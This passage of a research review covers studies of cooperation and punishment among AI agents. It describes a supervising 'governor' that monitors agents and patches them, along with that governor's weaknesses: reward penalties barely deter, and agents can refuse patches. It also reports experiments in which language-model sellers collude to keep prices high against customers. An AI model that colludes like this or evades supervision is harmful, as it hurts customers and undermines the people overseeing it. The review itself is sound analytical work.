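| New partners, with a longer chain of records | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

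Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, mediation, contracts and the longer chain of records can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. In practice, the models did much worse when their partners changed. The longer chain also covers each partner's earlier partners, which is supposed to help agents tell a justified punishment from an offence, but it led to slightly less cooperation than the simpler record.

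The models' treatment of good records helps explain this. They defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, as a punishment strategy requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent gained little by building a good record. Agents with records also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the threat of future punishment would produce. By contrast, a study cited by Tewolde and colleagues suggests that people give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

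The last column of the table is a limited test of equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues simulate a population in which models that earn more become more common. With repeated play, the population ends up cooperating almost fully, and none of the six models would earn more than the population average. This rules out at most five or six alternative strategies. A strategy that none of the models uses, such as defecting once every ten rounds, might still earn more.

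Selection can also favour cooperation that doesn't depend on punishment. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game where agents must together contribute enough to avoid a collective loss. If everyone gives exactly a fair share, one agent that stops contributing in the last round can often make the group fail, when it is too late to punish that agent. A group that has contributed more than that can still avoid the collective loss.

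### Penalties from a central layer

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that is closer to a supervisor than to the protocols in which agents punish each other. The system records agents' actions in a tamper-evident log. A component called the governor monitors the log for signs that agents are breaking a rule, estimates which agents are responsible, and intervenes. The governor may run on several machines, but the agents don't decide whom to punish or bear the burden of punishing.

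The governor has three main tools. It can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward, weaken the agent's communication links, or load a "safety head" into the agent's software that blocks forbidden actions. The penalty resembles a fine, whereas the safety head limits what the agent can do, whatever its incentives.

Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulation runs on two tasks: sharing a limited resource and contributing to a public good. The agents used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. Compared with the same learning method without supervision, the system reduced violations in 96% of 324 settings, with a median reduction of 11.9%.

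To find out which parts mattered, Alqithami ran versions with only some of them. These are the violation rates in the resource-sharing task:

| Agents | No supervision | Reward penalties only | Software patches only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

The penalties had almost no effect, and the patches account for nearly all the improvement. Alqithami nonetheless concludes that local penalties are enough to stabilise the whole system, citing a theorem about them. The theorem requires the total penalty over a window of H steps to exceed a malicious agent's gain in one step, but its proof assumes that the penalty exceeds the gain in every step.

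With a window of 25 steps, a gain of 1 per step and a penalty of 0.05 per step, the penalties add up to 1.25, which satisfies the theorem's condition. But the agent can gain 25 over the same window, so it is still better off by 23.75. Only a penalty above 1 per step would deter it.

The improvement also shrinks as the number of agents grows. With 500 agents, the full system reduced violations by only 1.5%, or by 4.1% when one agent in twenty was malicious. An operator can patch only software it controls, so users of a file-sharing network who wanted to defect could refuse the patch.

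### Forcing an agent to cheat

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Teo, and Alqithami all measure how agents behave on average, which can't show whether an agent would gain by deviating. Tran and Yu (2026) test this directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by making an agent deviate.

The agents are two competing sellers that set prices repeatedly. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. A cartel of this kind depends on punishment just as an exchange of files does, but here customers lose if the agents cooperate.

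Tran and Yu copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. Both versions then continue with the same random numbers, so any difference comes from the cut, apart from some noise in running the models. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period. The test compares the deviator's profits in the two versions over that period and the next four to eight.

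A seller maximising only its current profit would lower its price by about 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit that a rival cut. Matching part of a cut is therefore not necessarily punishment, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response and for a loss to the seller that cheated.

| Sellers | Rival's price cut, per unit of the forced cut | Result for the seller that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 1.30 | Lost |
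| Small language model trained against itself | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| The same model trained against tit-for-tat | 0.00 | Gained |
| The same model trained against a cheater | 1.00 | Lost |
| GPT-5.2 without extra training | 1.01 | No clear gain or loss |

Q-learning is an older method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The small language model is Qwen3-0.6B, and in each test it faced a copy of itself.

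In both the third and fourth rows, the two copies charged twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. But the model trained against tit-for-tat had learned only not to cheat a rival that punished. It had never needed to punish anyone, so when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other did nothing and the first copy gained. The model trained against a cheater had learned to match price cuts, so its copies deterred each other from cutting prices.

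Even this pair was not in equilibrium. The two copies charged more than the price that would have maximised their joint profit, so a cut of up to 5% was profitable even when the rival matched it. Cuts of 20% lost money. Only four of the nine training runs produced copies that enforced a high price against a 10% cut.

Tran and Yu check a few sizes of price cut from a few starting points. These checks can refute an equilibrium, as the 5% cut does, but proving one by the one-shot deviation principle would require checking every one-period deviation after every possible history.

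Among models without special training, GPT-5.2 showed the clearest sign of punishment. It fully matched a 10% price cut, but stopped matching when told that only the current period counted. However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

Agents' statements are a poor predictor of whether they will punish. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. This is a reason for caution about *CoopEval*'s finding that models usually justify their choices by self-interest and equilibrium reasoning.

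Tran and Yu also studied why learning agents fail to discover stronger punishments. In their training runs, the cheater undercut its rival in about half of all periods unless the rival started a price war, which stopped the cheating for ten periods. A price war would have been profitable, but none of the language models learned to start one. In each of nine training runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learning programs, which try every price, found it in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

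When the researchers forced the model to start a price war after one in ten cheats, it learned to do so by itself in all four runs. But in three of them, it started price wars only in situations like those it had practised in. Its copies settled at a price that the cheater never charged, and if one copy then cut its price by 10%, the other matched the cut once instead of starting a price war, and the cut was profitable.
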